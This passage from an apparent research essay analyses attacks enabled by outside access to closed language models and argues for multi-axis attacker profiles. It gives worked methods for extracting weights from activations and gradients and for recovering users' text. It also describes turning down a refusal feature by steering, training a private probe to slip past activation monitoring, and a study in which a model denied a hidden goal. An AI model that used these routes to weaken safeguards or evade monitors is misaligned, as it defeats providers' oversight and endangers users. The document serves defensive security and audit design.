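The only solution is a = 1 and b = 1, so the row is (1, 1). If the second vector had been (4, 2), its equation would have been the first one doubled, and many rows would have fitted. Real values contain rounding errors, and least squares reduces their effect by fitting more samples than the minimum.

An attacker can collect these samples quickly, because a model computes a hidden vector at every token of a text. OpenAI's ada model had a width of 1,024, so 1,024 varied tokens with full logits would have been enough to extract W. Carlini and colleagues needed up to 20 million queries to extract it without activations. If a service returns log-probabilities instead of logits, the attacker cannot recover all of W, as in the attack from outputs alone.

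Gradients reveal even more than activations. A gradient measures how much one number changes when another changes slightly. For the token above, the logit is g₁ + g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the entries of the hidden vector, so its gradient with respect to the hidden vector is (1, 1). This is the token's row, so an attacker can get the row from one request without solving any equations. NNsight exposes gradients as well as activations because many interpretability methods need them.

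### Copying the layers in between

The same method can work deeper in the model. Most of the weights in a transformer layer are in matrices that multiply one vector to produce another, and NNsight can return the input and output of each one. A user who saves both can solve for the matrix, as with the last layer, if the inputs vary enough. Casper and colleagues warn that returning products of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct the parameters, whereas sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be safe. They conclude that banning weight sharing is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a model.

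If the provider returns only the activations between whole layers, the problem becomes harder. Each layer includes nonlinear steps, so least squares no longer gives its weights. The attacker can still train a substitute f for each layer by minimising

Σ ‖f(xₖ) − xₖ₊₁‖²

where xₖ and xₖ₊₁ are the activations before and after the layer. This should be easier than distilling a model from its text, because every layer has its own target and the attacker can train the substitutes separately. But the result would imitate the layer without sharing its weights, and it might fail on inputs unlike those in the attacker's sample. Small errors in early layers would also grow in later ones. How well the method would work on a frontier model is an open question.

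### Recovering what users typed

On NDIF, researchers read activations for their own prompts, so they learn nothing about other people's prompts. The privacy risk arises when a provider stores activations from real conversations or shares them with an auditor.

In chatbot language models, the activations at one token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Someone who can run the same model can therefore recover a text from its activations one token at a time, by trying each token in the vocabulary until the activations match. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 50-token message takes at most 1.6 million trials, while testing whole messages would take 32,000⁵⁰. Recovering text from an embedding is harder, because one vector has to represent the whole text. Averaging activations over a reply blocks this token-by-token search, but the average may still reveal the topic or some of the wording.

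Gradients can also leak text. Suppose an auditor requests the gradients for a private conversation, which show how training on it would change the model's weights. For the correct next token, the gradient for its row of W is the hidden vector multiplied by the prediction error. If the hidden vector is (2, 1) and the model gave that token a probability of 0.6, the error is −0.4 and the gradient is (−0.8, −0.4), which lies along the same line as the hidden vector. Gradients for the table that converts tokens into vectors reveal even more. If the model doesn't reuse that table as its last layer, only the rows for tokens in the conversation have nonzero gradients, so the auditor learns which words the conversation contained. Combining many conversations in one gradient makes these inferences less precise.

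### Writing activations

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "Model Internals (Read)" and "Model Internals (Write)" as separate types of access. The write category includes both steering and fine-tuning.

A user who can write activations can recover the last layer's weight matrix W even if the service withholds activations. With a hidden vector of width 2, replacing the vector with (1, 0) just before the last multiplication makes the returned logits equal the first column of W, and (0, 1) gives the second. Recovering W from a model of width 8,192 would take 8,192 such requests. A service that offers only named features, as Anthropic's did, is safer in this respect because the user doesn't know which direction each feature adds.

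Steering can also strengthen or weaken safeguards. Goodfire modified a Llama model to turn up its refusal feature when it detected a jailbreak attempt, and reported that this made the model much more resistant. Kwon's prefill experiments are further evidence that such signals affect refusals, so a user with unrestricted control could probably weaken a model's safeguards by turning the same feature down. The closed model would then behave more like a version without refusal training, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack. A separate filter on the model's replies would still work, unless the audit required the provider to switch it off.

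Read access can also help an attacker get past safeguards. If the provider monitors activations with a probe, a user who can read them can train a similar probe and test requests against it in private. Gradients make it easier to search for inputs that cause failures. Attackers can already get some of this help from open models. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed against an open model.

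### What each protection removes

Providers can protect research access in several ways, and each has a cost for auditors.

| Protection | What it removes | What it leaves | Audits it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation on the provider's servers | Downloading the weights | Any reading, steering or training that the interface permits | Tests on hardware that the auditor controls |
| Limits on returned data | Bulk reading of activations and gradients | Steering, and scores that the server computes | Open-ended searches for unexpected features |
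| On-site work | Remote use and taking files away | Full reading and writing during the visit | Continuous monitoring from outside |
| Secure hardware | The auditor's view of the weights and the provider's view of the tests | Any code that both sides approve | Improvised follow-up tests without new approval |
| Logging | Nothing directly, but misuse becomes traceable | Every operation | Tests that must stay secret from the provider |
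| Vetting | All access for people who fail the checks | Every operation for those who pass | Audits by people whom the provider or regulator rejects |
| Contracts | Nothing directly, but leaks carry penalties | Every operation | Public audits, if the contract forbids publication |

Limits on returned data need careful design, because some, such as averaging, do not stop the attack on the last layer. In the example, the two hidden vectors average to (1.5, 2) and the two logits average to 3.5, which still fits the row (1, 1) because 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. Each pair of averages gives the attacker one more equation, so the provider would have to limit how many pairs it returns.

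A cap on the total data an auditor can take away is more reliable. The weights of a 65-billion-parameter model take up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a one-gigabyte cap limits the auditor to about 0.8% of that amount. But the whole last layer of LLaMA's 65-billion-parameter version would fit under that cap, since it takes up only about half a gigabyte. An imitation of the model may also need much less data than an exact copy.

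Aggregation is more useful for protecting users. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage data through Anthropic Insights, a privacy-preserving analysis tool. The tool does not let researchers examine the model's activations.

Logging, vetting and contracts depend on people following rules or on the provider noticing when they don't. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests adding accounts that expire automatically and limiting each auditor to the access their role requires. These measures help with two of the risks that Hurel and colleagues list, stolen credentials and accounts that stay active after an audit ends. Someone who steals an auditor's login gets every oracle in that auditor's profile, so removing the ones the audit doesn't need also limits the damage.

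On-site work gives auditors the most freedom, since they can inspect the model without sending large files over the internet. But Casper and colleagues doubt that, without support from the law, companies could get auditors to follow protective rules as reliably as employees do.

### Pilots with secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor also signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software it is running, so outsiders can check the software before sending anything. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used an enclave to test a closed Google model with questions Google could not see.

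1. Either side starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other advantage.
2. Both sides check the signed hash against the software they expect.
3. The provider uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test. Either can first offer a mock version so that the other can write compatible code.
4. The enclave runs code only after both sides approve it. Either side may hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
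5. The evaluator receives aggregate scores.

A 2024 pilot with OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested only GPT-2, on five rows of data. The new pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, and on a set from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in that country. Trask and colleagues believe this is the first time the technology has protected both one organisation's frontier-class weights and another's closed benchmark.

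The evaluators kept their questions secret but saw less of the model's behaviour than an ordinary customer would. Aggregate scores don't show which answers were surprising, so an evaluator can't investigate one without running more approved code. The evaluators also had to trust the hardware makers. An enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and a hardware maker work together against them, and in this case Google owned both the model and the cloud.

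A second test did involve activations. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on secure hardware while a tool recorded its activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the secure mode added 33% to 38% to the running time. Both work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform.

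That percentage leaves out most of the slowdown. The recording tool has to turn off a shortcut that normally lets the graphics processor replay a whole step from a single instruction. In timings for another model, the ordinary set-up took 0.445 seconds, recording without secure mode took 1.567 seconds, and recording with secure mode took 2.168 seconds. An audit that recorded in secure mode would therefore take nearly five times as long as normal use. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect software that keeps the shortcut for layers that aren't being recorded to reduce the slowdown.

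Neither the Gemini pilot nor Pour Demain's test shows that a provider can safely give outsiders activations from a closed model. The pilot used a closed model but returned no activations, and the test recorded activations from an open model. The abstract of *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a design that would combine a closed model with access to activations, using an interface that returns analytical signals without the raw parameters and a controlled exit for results. It says the secure hardware is ready for production, but developers still have to build and test the interface. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), however, says it is unclear how well current versions of the hardware would withstand a determined attack.

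Secure hardware can also interfere with other protections. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that such systems disable debugging features, which makes it impossible to monitor or alter what they run. If the provider can't see an auditor's requests, it can't log them or notice misuse. The provider and auditor could agree to include a monitor in the approved software, but the auditor would have to accept that the monitor might reveal something about the tests.

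### Evidence of abuse by auditors

In a Google-funded project, Hurel and colleagues looked for real examples of the risks of outside access, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They warn that their examples are not necessarily about evaluators and that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their cases include a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets, and a contractor that left guidance for training Anthropic's AI in a publicly accessible folder. None involves an auditor using activations to copy a model or bypass its safeguards.

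The nearest case is Meta's LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, so vetting alone can fail. But Meta had given the researchers the files themselves. If they had instead run their computations on Meta's servers, they would not have had the weights.

The lack of known abuse is only weak evidence that giving auditors access is safe. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose few incidents and that no comprehensive framework exists for reporting them. Outside auditors have also rarely had access to the internals of closed models, so they have had few chances to misuse it. The mathematical evidence that weights can be extracted is much stronger, since anyone who can save the right inputs and outputs can solve for a weight matrix.

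That is a good reason to restrict particular combinations of affordances, but a weak reason to refuse all access to activations. For example, an auditor could run Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection test without the affordances that reveal weights most directly, which are gradients, steering, and the input and output of any one matrix.

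## Whether one scale can order the cases

The table compares ten attackers, from an outsider with no access to someone who has downloaded a model's weights. It includes METR's investigators because anyone who stole an investigator's credentials would have the same access.

| Attacker | Knows beforehand | Can read | Can write | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a leaked description | The architecture | Nothing | Nothing | No queries | No effect on the model |
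| Caller using logit bias before March 2024 | How language models generally work | Log-probabilities of five tokens | Prompts and token biases | $4, up to 20 million queries | ada's last layer, up to an unknown matrix |
| Fine-tuning customer | Almost nothing | Replies | Prompts and training examples | 100 examples with safe answers | GPT-4's most harmful answers rose from 0.8% to 71.2% |
| Customer who reads the training loss | Almost nothing | Loss on single examples | Training examples and settings | 90 free training jobs per injection | Prompt injections on Gemini 1.0 Pro worked 82% of the time, up from 42.5% |
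| Thief who can query the encoder | Which encoder the firm used | Stolen vectors, and vectors for any text | Texts to embed | About 5 million training passages | 92% of 32-token texts recovered exactly |
| Thief with vectors alone | Nothing about the encoder | Stolen vectors | Nothing | A million vectors | Up to 80% of 50 emails leaked information |
| Caller who can prefill | Almost nothing | Replies | Prompts and the start of the reply | One request per attempt | A small open model refused 3 of 100 harmful requests instead of all 100 |
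| Company distilling Claude | Public documentation | Replies | Prompts | Over 151 million exchanges | Training data for a rival model |
| METR's investigators | Published accounts of the incident | Transcripts with raw reasoning | Nothing in the main model | Six days at OpenAI | An account of what the agents did |
| Holder of downloaded weights | The weights | Everything the model computes | Any change to their own copy | 40 combinations of settings per attack | Harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1 on all 21 models tested |

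The outsider knows more about the target than most of the other attackers but achieves the least, so we can't rank the attackers by knowledge. We can't rank them by results either, because recovering an email and copying a layer are different goals. A ranking has to compare what two attackers could do to the same system.

### Ranking attackers by simulation

An attacker profile has three parts: prior knowledge K₀, a set of oracles O, and a budget b of queries, money, time and accounts. Profile A is at least as strong as profile B if an attacker with profile A can, within A's budget, work out everything in B's prior knowledge and reproduce the effect of any call to B's oracles.

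The idea is an old one in this field. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes attackers with a network's architecture and weights as having enough information to simulate it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, made a formal ordering out of this for attacks on image classifiers. In their system, one oracle dominates another if an efficient program can compute the weaker oracle's output from the stronger one's. The parameters determine a classifier's scores for any image, and the highest score determines the label, so

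parameters > scores > labels

The parameters also dominate the architecture. But the architecture alone does not give an attacker any scores, and the scores do not directly give the architecture, so neither dominates the other. The ordering is therefore partial, meaning it leaves some pairs unranked. The outsider and the fine-tuning customer are another such pair. If they worked together, their combined profile would outrank both individual profiles.

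Fenaux and Kerschbaum's ordering compares only what the oracles return, so it ignores cost. Suppose one caller receives log-probabilities and another sees only the sampled token. The caller without log-probabilities can estimate a token's probability p by sending the same prompt n times and counting how often the token appears. The typical error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a token's probability p is 0.01, reducing the error to a tenth of p takes about 9,900 requests. If p is one in a million, it takes about 100 million. A caller with a large budget can therefore estimate log-probabilities for common tokens but not for rare ones.

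The budget has to be a fixed amount for each attacker. If a simulation could instead use up to ten times the resources of the original attack, A might need ten times B's resources to simulate B, and B might need ten times C's to simulate C. A could then need a hundred times C's resources to simulate C, which is over the limit. A would outrank B and B would outrank C, but A would not outrank C. With fixed budgets, A outranks B only if A's budget covers everything B can do, including simulating C, so A also outranks C.

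This test is stricter than the usual sense of "stronger". *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) compares an insider who has a network's intrusion-detection model with an eavesdropper who has only recordings of its traffic, and calls the insider strictly stronger. But the insider cannot reconstruct the traffic from the model, so under this test neither attacker ranks above the other unless the insider also has the recordings.

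### Two black-box models with different affordances

This problem interfered with an experiment by Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), who tested in *Spilling the Beans* whether fine-tuning could make a model admit to a hidden objective. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They then gave the model longer tasks, in which the system prompt set a secret second goal, such as getting a user's email address, and told the model not to reveal it.

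When asked about secret goals, the original model always denied having one. The retrained model nearly always told the truth, with an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). It also revealed 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

The researchers wanted to compare fine-tuning with a prefill that began the model's confession, but they could not test both on one model. Only Anthropic's API supported prefills, and it did not allow fine-tuning. OpenAI's API allowed fine-tuning, so on GPT-4.1 they replaced the prefill with a weaker method, an invented earlier reply. They tested true prefills separately on Claude Sonnet 4. The weaker method recovered none of the details from GPT-4.1, but a true prefill might have done better.

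Both models were black-box by the usual definition, but neither company's customers could fully reproduce the access that the other's had. An OpenAI customer could train a model to begin its replies in a certain way, but the result would be a different model. An Anthropic customer could put example conversations in the prompt, but only as many as would fit, and the weights would stay the same. Amazon has sold fine-tuning for Claude to enterprise customers, which gives them a different profile from customers of Anthropic's own API.

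Anthropic's newer models reject prefills, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. Customers of both companies have lost an affordance, but the models are still black-box.

The label can also stay the same when a provider adds an affordance. *Position: Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes letting customers send vectors to a model in place of words. It describes the attacker as black-box and argues that the change adds no fundamentally new attack surface, because attackers would still observe only outputs. That is reasonable as a claim about what attackers can learn, but it doesn't settle what they can make the model do. Most vectors match no word, so a customer who can send only text cannot simulate one who can send vectors.

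### What an attacker with the weights cannot do

Someone who has stolen a closed model's weights can sample from, retrain and steer the model and read its activations on their own hardware, without rate limits or monitoring. But they can do this only to a copy, which lacks several things an attacker might want, so they may not belong at the top of every scale.

Someone who steals a copy of a model cannot change the version that other people use, while someone who plants conversations in its training data might be able to. The thief also cannot see other customers' conversations or stored vectors.

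A model's weights do not contain the system prompt, because the provider adds it when the model runs. *Just Ask* (2026) studies attackers who know only that they are talking to a language model through a chat API, and who extract hidden system prompts by sending text and reading the replies. Someone who stole the weights but had no account with the provider could not do this.

The stolen copy also lacks the provider's filters. *STACK* (2025) describes attackers on a system that combines a model with separate safeguard models. It considers how much access attackers have to each component and whether they can reach the components separately. In the case it treats as more realistic, attackers must send each request through the whole system, so they can test the output filter only with replies that the main model writes. The thief can find out which requests the stolen model will answer, but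 not which answers the live filter would block.

Even in a small system, many pairs of attackers can't be ranked by access. Suppose a system has an input filter, a model and an output filter, and an attacker has either black-box or white-box access to each. This gives eight possible attackers and 28 pairs. In nine of those pairs, each attacker has white-box access to a component that the other can only query, so neither outranks the other. For example, one attacker might have white-box access only to the model, and the other only to the output filter.

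A thief who also has a paid account ranks above both an ordinary customer and a thief without an account. Calling all thieves "white-box" hides the difference between those who have an account and those who don't.

### Trading access for knowledge

Attackers can sometimes use one part of a profile to make up for another that is missing. Callers used their access to logit bias to learn a model's width. Knowledge of a similar model, called a surrogate, can also replace queries, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. Researchers call this transfer.

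Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, measured how many queries an attacker saves by using surrogate models. The attacker had four surrogates and wanted to make an image classifier give wrong answers. It first altered each image to fool the surrogates, then sent repeated queries to the target only for images that did not also fool the target. This took an average of 117 queries per image, compared with 2,317 for the same query attack without surrogates. Both attacks succeeded every time.

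An attacker without a surrogate might build one by querying the target. Suya and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. They warn that such methods can need millions of queries, and cite one that needs at least 4 million for classifiers of small images. If the resulting surrogate saved 2,200 queries per image, as in their experiment, the attacker would need to alter about 1,800 images to make up for the queries used to build it. An attacker with only one image to alter would use fewer queries by querying the target directly.

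Some attackers use transfer attacks that never query the target. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared published results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The best transfer attack fooled undefended classifiers 92.6% of the time, and the best white-box attack did so 99.96% of the time. The gap is approximate because the attacks came from different papers, which tested different models. Transfer was much less reliable against defended classifiers. On one of them, the same transfer attack raised the error rate from 12.9% on ordinary images to 21.6%.

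How much a fact helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker has. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that training data mattered little to attackers who had the parameters but was crucial for transfer attacks. Adding up fixed points for each fact and affordance therefore can't produce a single scale, because the points for training data would have to change with the rest of the attacker's profile.

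Measured success can also differ from the simulation order. Suya and colleagues adapted an attack to use the classifier's confidence in its top answer, and the adapted version mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only the label. An attacker who receives the confidence score can ignore it and run the label-only attack, so the extra information cannot make the attacker weaker. The result shows that researchers had not yet found a good way to use the score. A scale built from the success rates of published attacks would partly measure how much work researchers had put into each setting.

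### The case for a single scale

Still, a good argument for a single scale is that tests with strong access can set an upper limit on what weaker attackers achieve, so evaluators would need only one demanding test. The best evidence for this comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B "unlearn" hazardous biology, which produced 65 versions of the model. They tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the input and six that changed the model's weights or activations. For each version, they compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best input attack, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an input attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least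 as well on 60 of the 65.

The differences were often large. For example, the version with the best balance of unlearning and general ability answered 26% of the hazardous questions correctly. The best input attack raised this to 28%, and the best tampering attack to 66%. An evaluator who tried only input attacks would have thought the model had lost the knowledge.

Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could do, but not a guaranteed upper limit, because it did worse than prompting on one version in the main test and five in the other. All 65 versions came from one small model. Fine-tuning a copy also doesn't test live filters or other users' data, so the experiment provides no evidence about them.

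Che and colleagues also found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked across the 65 versions. Evaluators may therefore not need a long list of tests, but a single robustness score would have lost some of the differences between versions.

Researchers can also choose their assumptions so that a scale works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) uses three levels: complete knowledge of the model, queries that return scores, and queries that return only the final output. An attacker at each level can simulate the levels below it. Every attacker has a large computing budget, because the paper tests whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much computation that takes. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses only two levels, black-box and white-box, after assuming that attackers cannot fine-tune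 the model, prefill its replies or see its training data. These assumptions are sensible for studying prompts, but they leave out the affordances that are hardest to rank.

Regulators have a practical reason to prefer levels because a law can require "Level 2" more easily than it can list every oracle. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, with the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI and the next as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible. The levels rank audits by how much confidence they give and how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. Access is meant to be proportionate to the level and scope of the audit, so a regulator could use the levels and still write a separate access list for each kind of audit.

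Ranking access itself is harder to do consistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* includes the ability to fine-tune in its definition of white-box access, but its detailed list puts fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access.

Long profiles also produce more combinations than researchers will ever test. Ten affordances that a provider can switch on or off give 1,024. Suya and colleagues sorted 164 attacks into a grid of 24 settings, and 12 of the settings were empty. Only one attack was designed for an API that returns scores for just the top few answers, although this is a common commercial arrangement. But merging the settings into one black-box category would only have hidden the shortage of evidence.

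One scale can order some of the cases. A thief who can query the encoder outranks one who has only the vectors. Someone who can read a model's hidden vectors and logits outranks a caller who receives log-probabilities, because they can solve for the model's last layer and compute any log-probability. The scale works when the attackers have the same target and similar budgets, and differ mainly in how much they can read. It cannot rank prefill against fine-tuning or a customer against a weight thief, and it cannot place METR's investigators, who had extensive records of a model they could not query. These situations are common for a closed model, so a single label is not enough to describe its attackers.

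A higher rank on the scale does not mean greater danger. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places grey-box access on a spectrum between black-box and white-box, but notes that several high-impact attacks on AI agents, including prompt injection, need only black-box access.

### Proposals with several axes

Several researchers have replaced the single scale with separate axes. Suya and colleagues use four: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much each answer reveals, how good the attacker's own data is, and how much of it the attacker has. Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort the attacker's information by whether it concerns the model, the data, the training or the defences.

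In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Positions include outsider, ordinary user and component supplier. Chu does not rank the goals and says that the actors "are not totally ordered", because a malicious operator and a malicious supplier threaten different parts of the system.

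The fine-tuning customer is again a useful test.

| Proposal | How it would describe the fine-tuning customer | What the description leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Suya and colleagues | Can query the target and receives some feedback | Fine-tuning, since the scheme does not cover changes to the target model |
| Fenaux and Kerschbaum | Has query access to the model's outputs | The ability to change the model |
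| *STACK* | Has black-box access to a model behind filters | The ability to retrain the model |
| Chu | A semi-trusted user with black-box knowledge and perhaps a long campaign | What separates this customer from a persistent chat user |
| Villa and colleagues | Can query the model, choose its context and replace the last round of training data | The training loss, log-probabilities and the number of jobs |

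Villa and colleagues' scheme comes closest because its flags include changes to training data, but it doesn't cover partial views of the model, which the other proposals handle better. Suya and colleagues' axes are useful for recording what an attacker already has, especially data that could help train a surrogate. *STACK* adds that a hosted service has several parts. An attacker profile can include all of this, because it can also list which part of the system each oracle reaches.

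### One hosted model, described twice

Suppose a company sells access to a chat model. Customers can set the temperature, see log-probabilities and fine-tune the model. The company filters prompts and replies and adds a hidden system prompt. A threat model with a single label might read:

> The attacker has black-box access to the model.

A profile of the same attacker takes more space.

| Part of the profile | Entry |
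|---|---|
| Goal | Detailed help with a prohibited task |
| Prior knowledge | Public documentation, a leaked description of the architecture, and an open model of similar design |
| Sample | Accepts a prompt, a conversation history and a temperature, and returns text that has passed the filters |
| Score | Returns log-probabilities for the 20 likeliest tokens |
| Tune | Accepts training examples, and returns the new model's name and the average loss for each batch |
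| Not available | Prefill, activations, weights, filter scores and other customers' data |
| Budget | $10,000, 50 accounts and 20 training jobs |
| Possible knowledge afterwards | The system prompt and the model's width |

The entry for Score follows common practice. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that APIs typically return probabilities for at most 20 tokens, and treats that number as an adjustable setting of the oracle. It ranges from zero, where the caller sees only text, to the size of the vocabulary, where the caller sees a probability for every token. A provider can use a simple scale for this one setting, because a caller who sees 20 probabilities can do anything that a caller who sees five can do.

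The threat model should include the attacker's budget even when the company cannot enforce it exactly. Salem and colleagues note that a privacy game can include these limits as assumptions about the attacker, as part of the oracle or in the measure of success. At $0.055 per exchange, the estimate used earlier for Claude, an attacker with black-box access and $10,000 can make about 180,000 attempts. If the safeguards fail once in every 10,000 independent attempts, this attacker can expect about 18 successes. Someone on a free trial with 100 attempts also has black-box access, but has only about a 1% chance of even one success.

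The two descriptions lead to different defences.

| Decision | With the black-box label | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Test the model with prompts | Also test copies fine-tuned on harmful and harmless data |
| Fine-tuning jobs | No specific requirement | Review each dataset as a whole and test the retrained model |
| Training loss | No specific requirement | Report only averages over several examples |
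| New API features | Acceptable if the internals stay hidden | Test each one in combination with Score and Tune |
| Conversation history | Assume the model wrote its earlier replies | Assume the attacker may have written them |
| System prompt | Treat it as secret | Keep passwords and other secrets out of it |
| Query limits | Set them for each account | Also look for accounts that work together |

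The company would filter ordinary harmful requests and protect its weights under either description. It needs a separate profile for a weight thief, listing the weights under prior knowledge and no oracles on the hosted service. The filters and query limits do nothing against that attacker, so the company has to rely on preventing the theft and on whatever safety training survives further fine-tuning.

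Unlike the black-box label, the profile also shows the company what to review when the service changes. If the company closed the fine-tuning endpoint, it could remove Tune from the profile and stop screening new jobs, but it would still have to monitor retrained models that customers had kept. If it began to accept prefills, it would need to repeat its safety tests with the caller writing the start of the reply.
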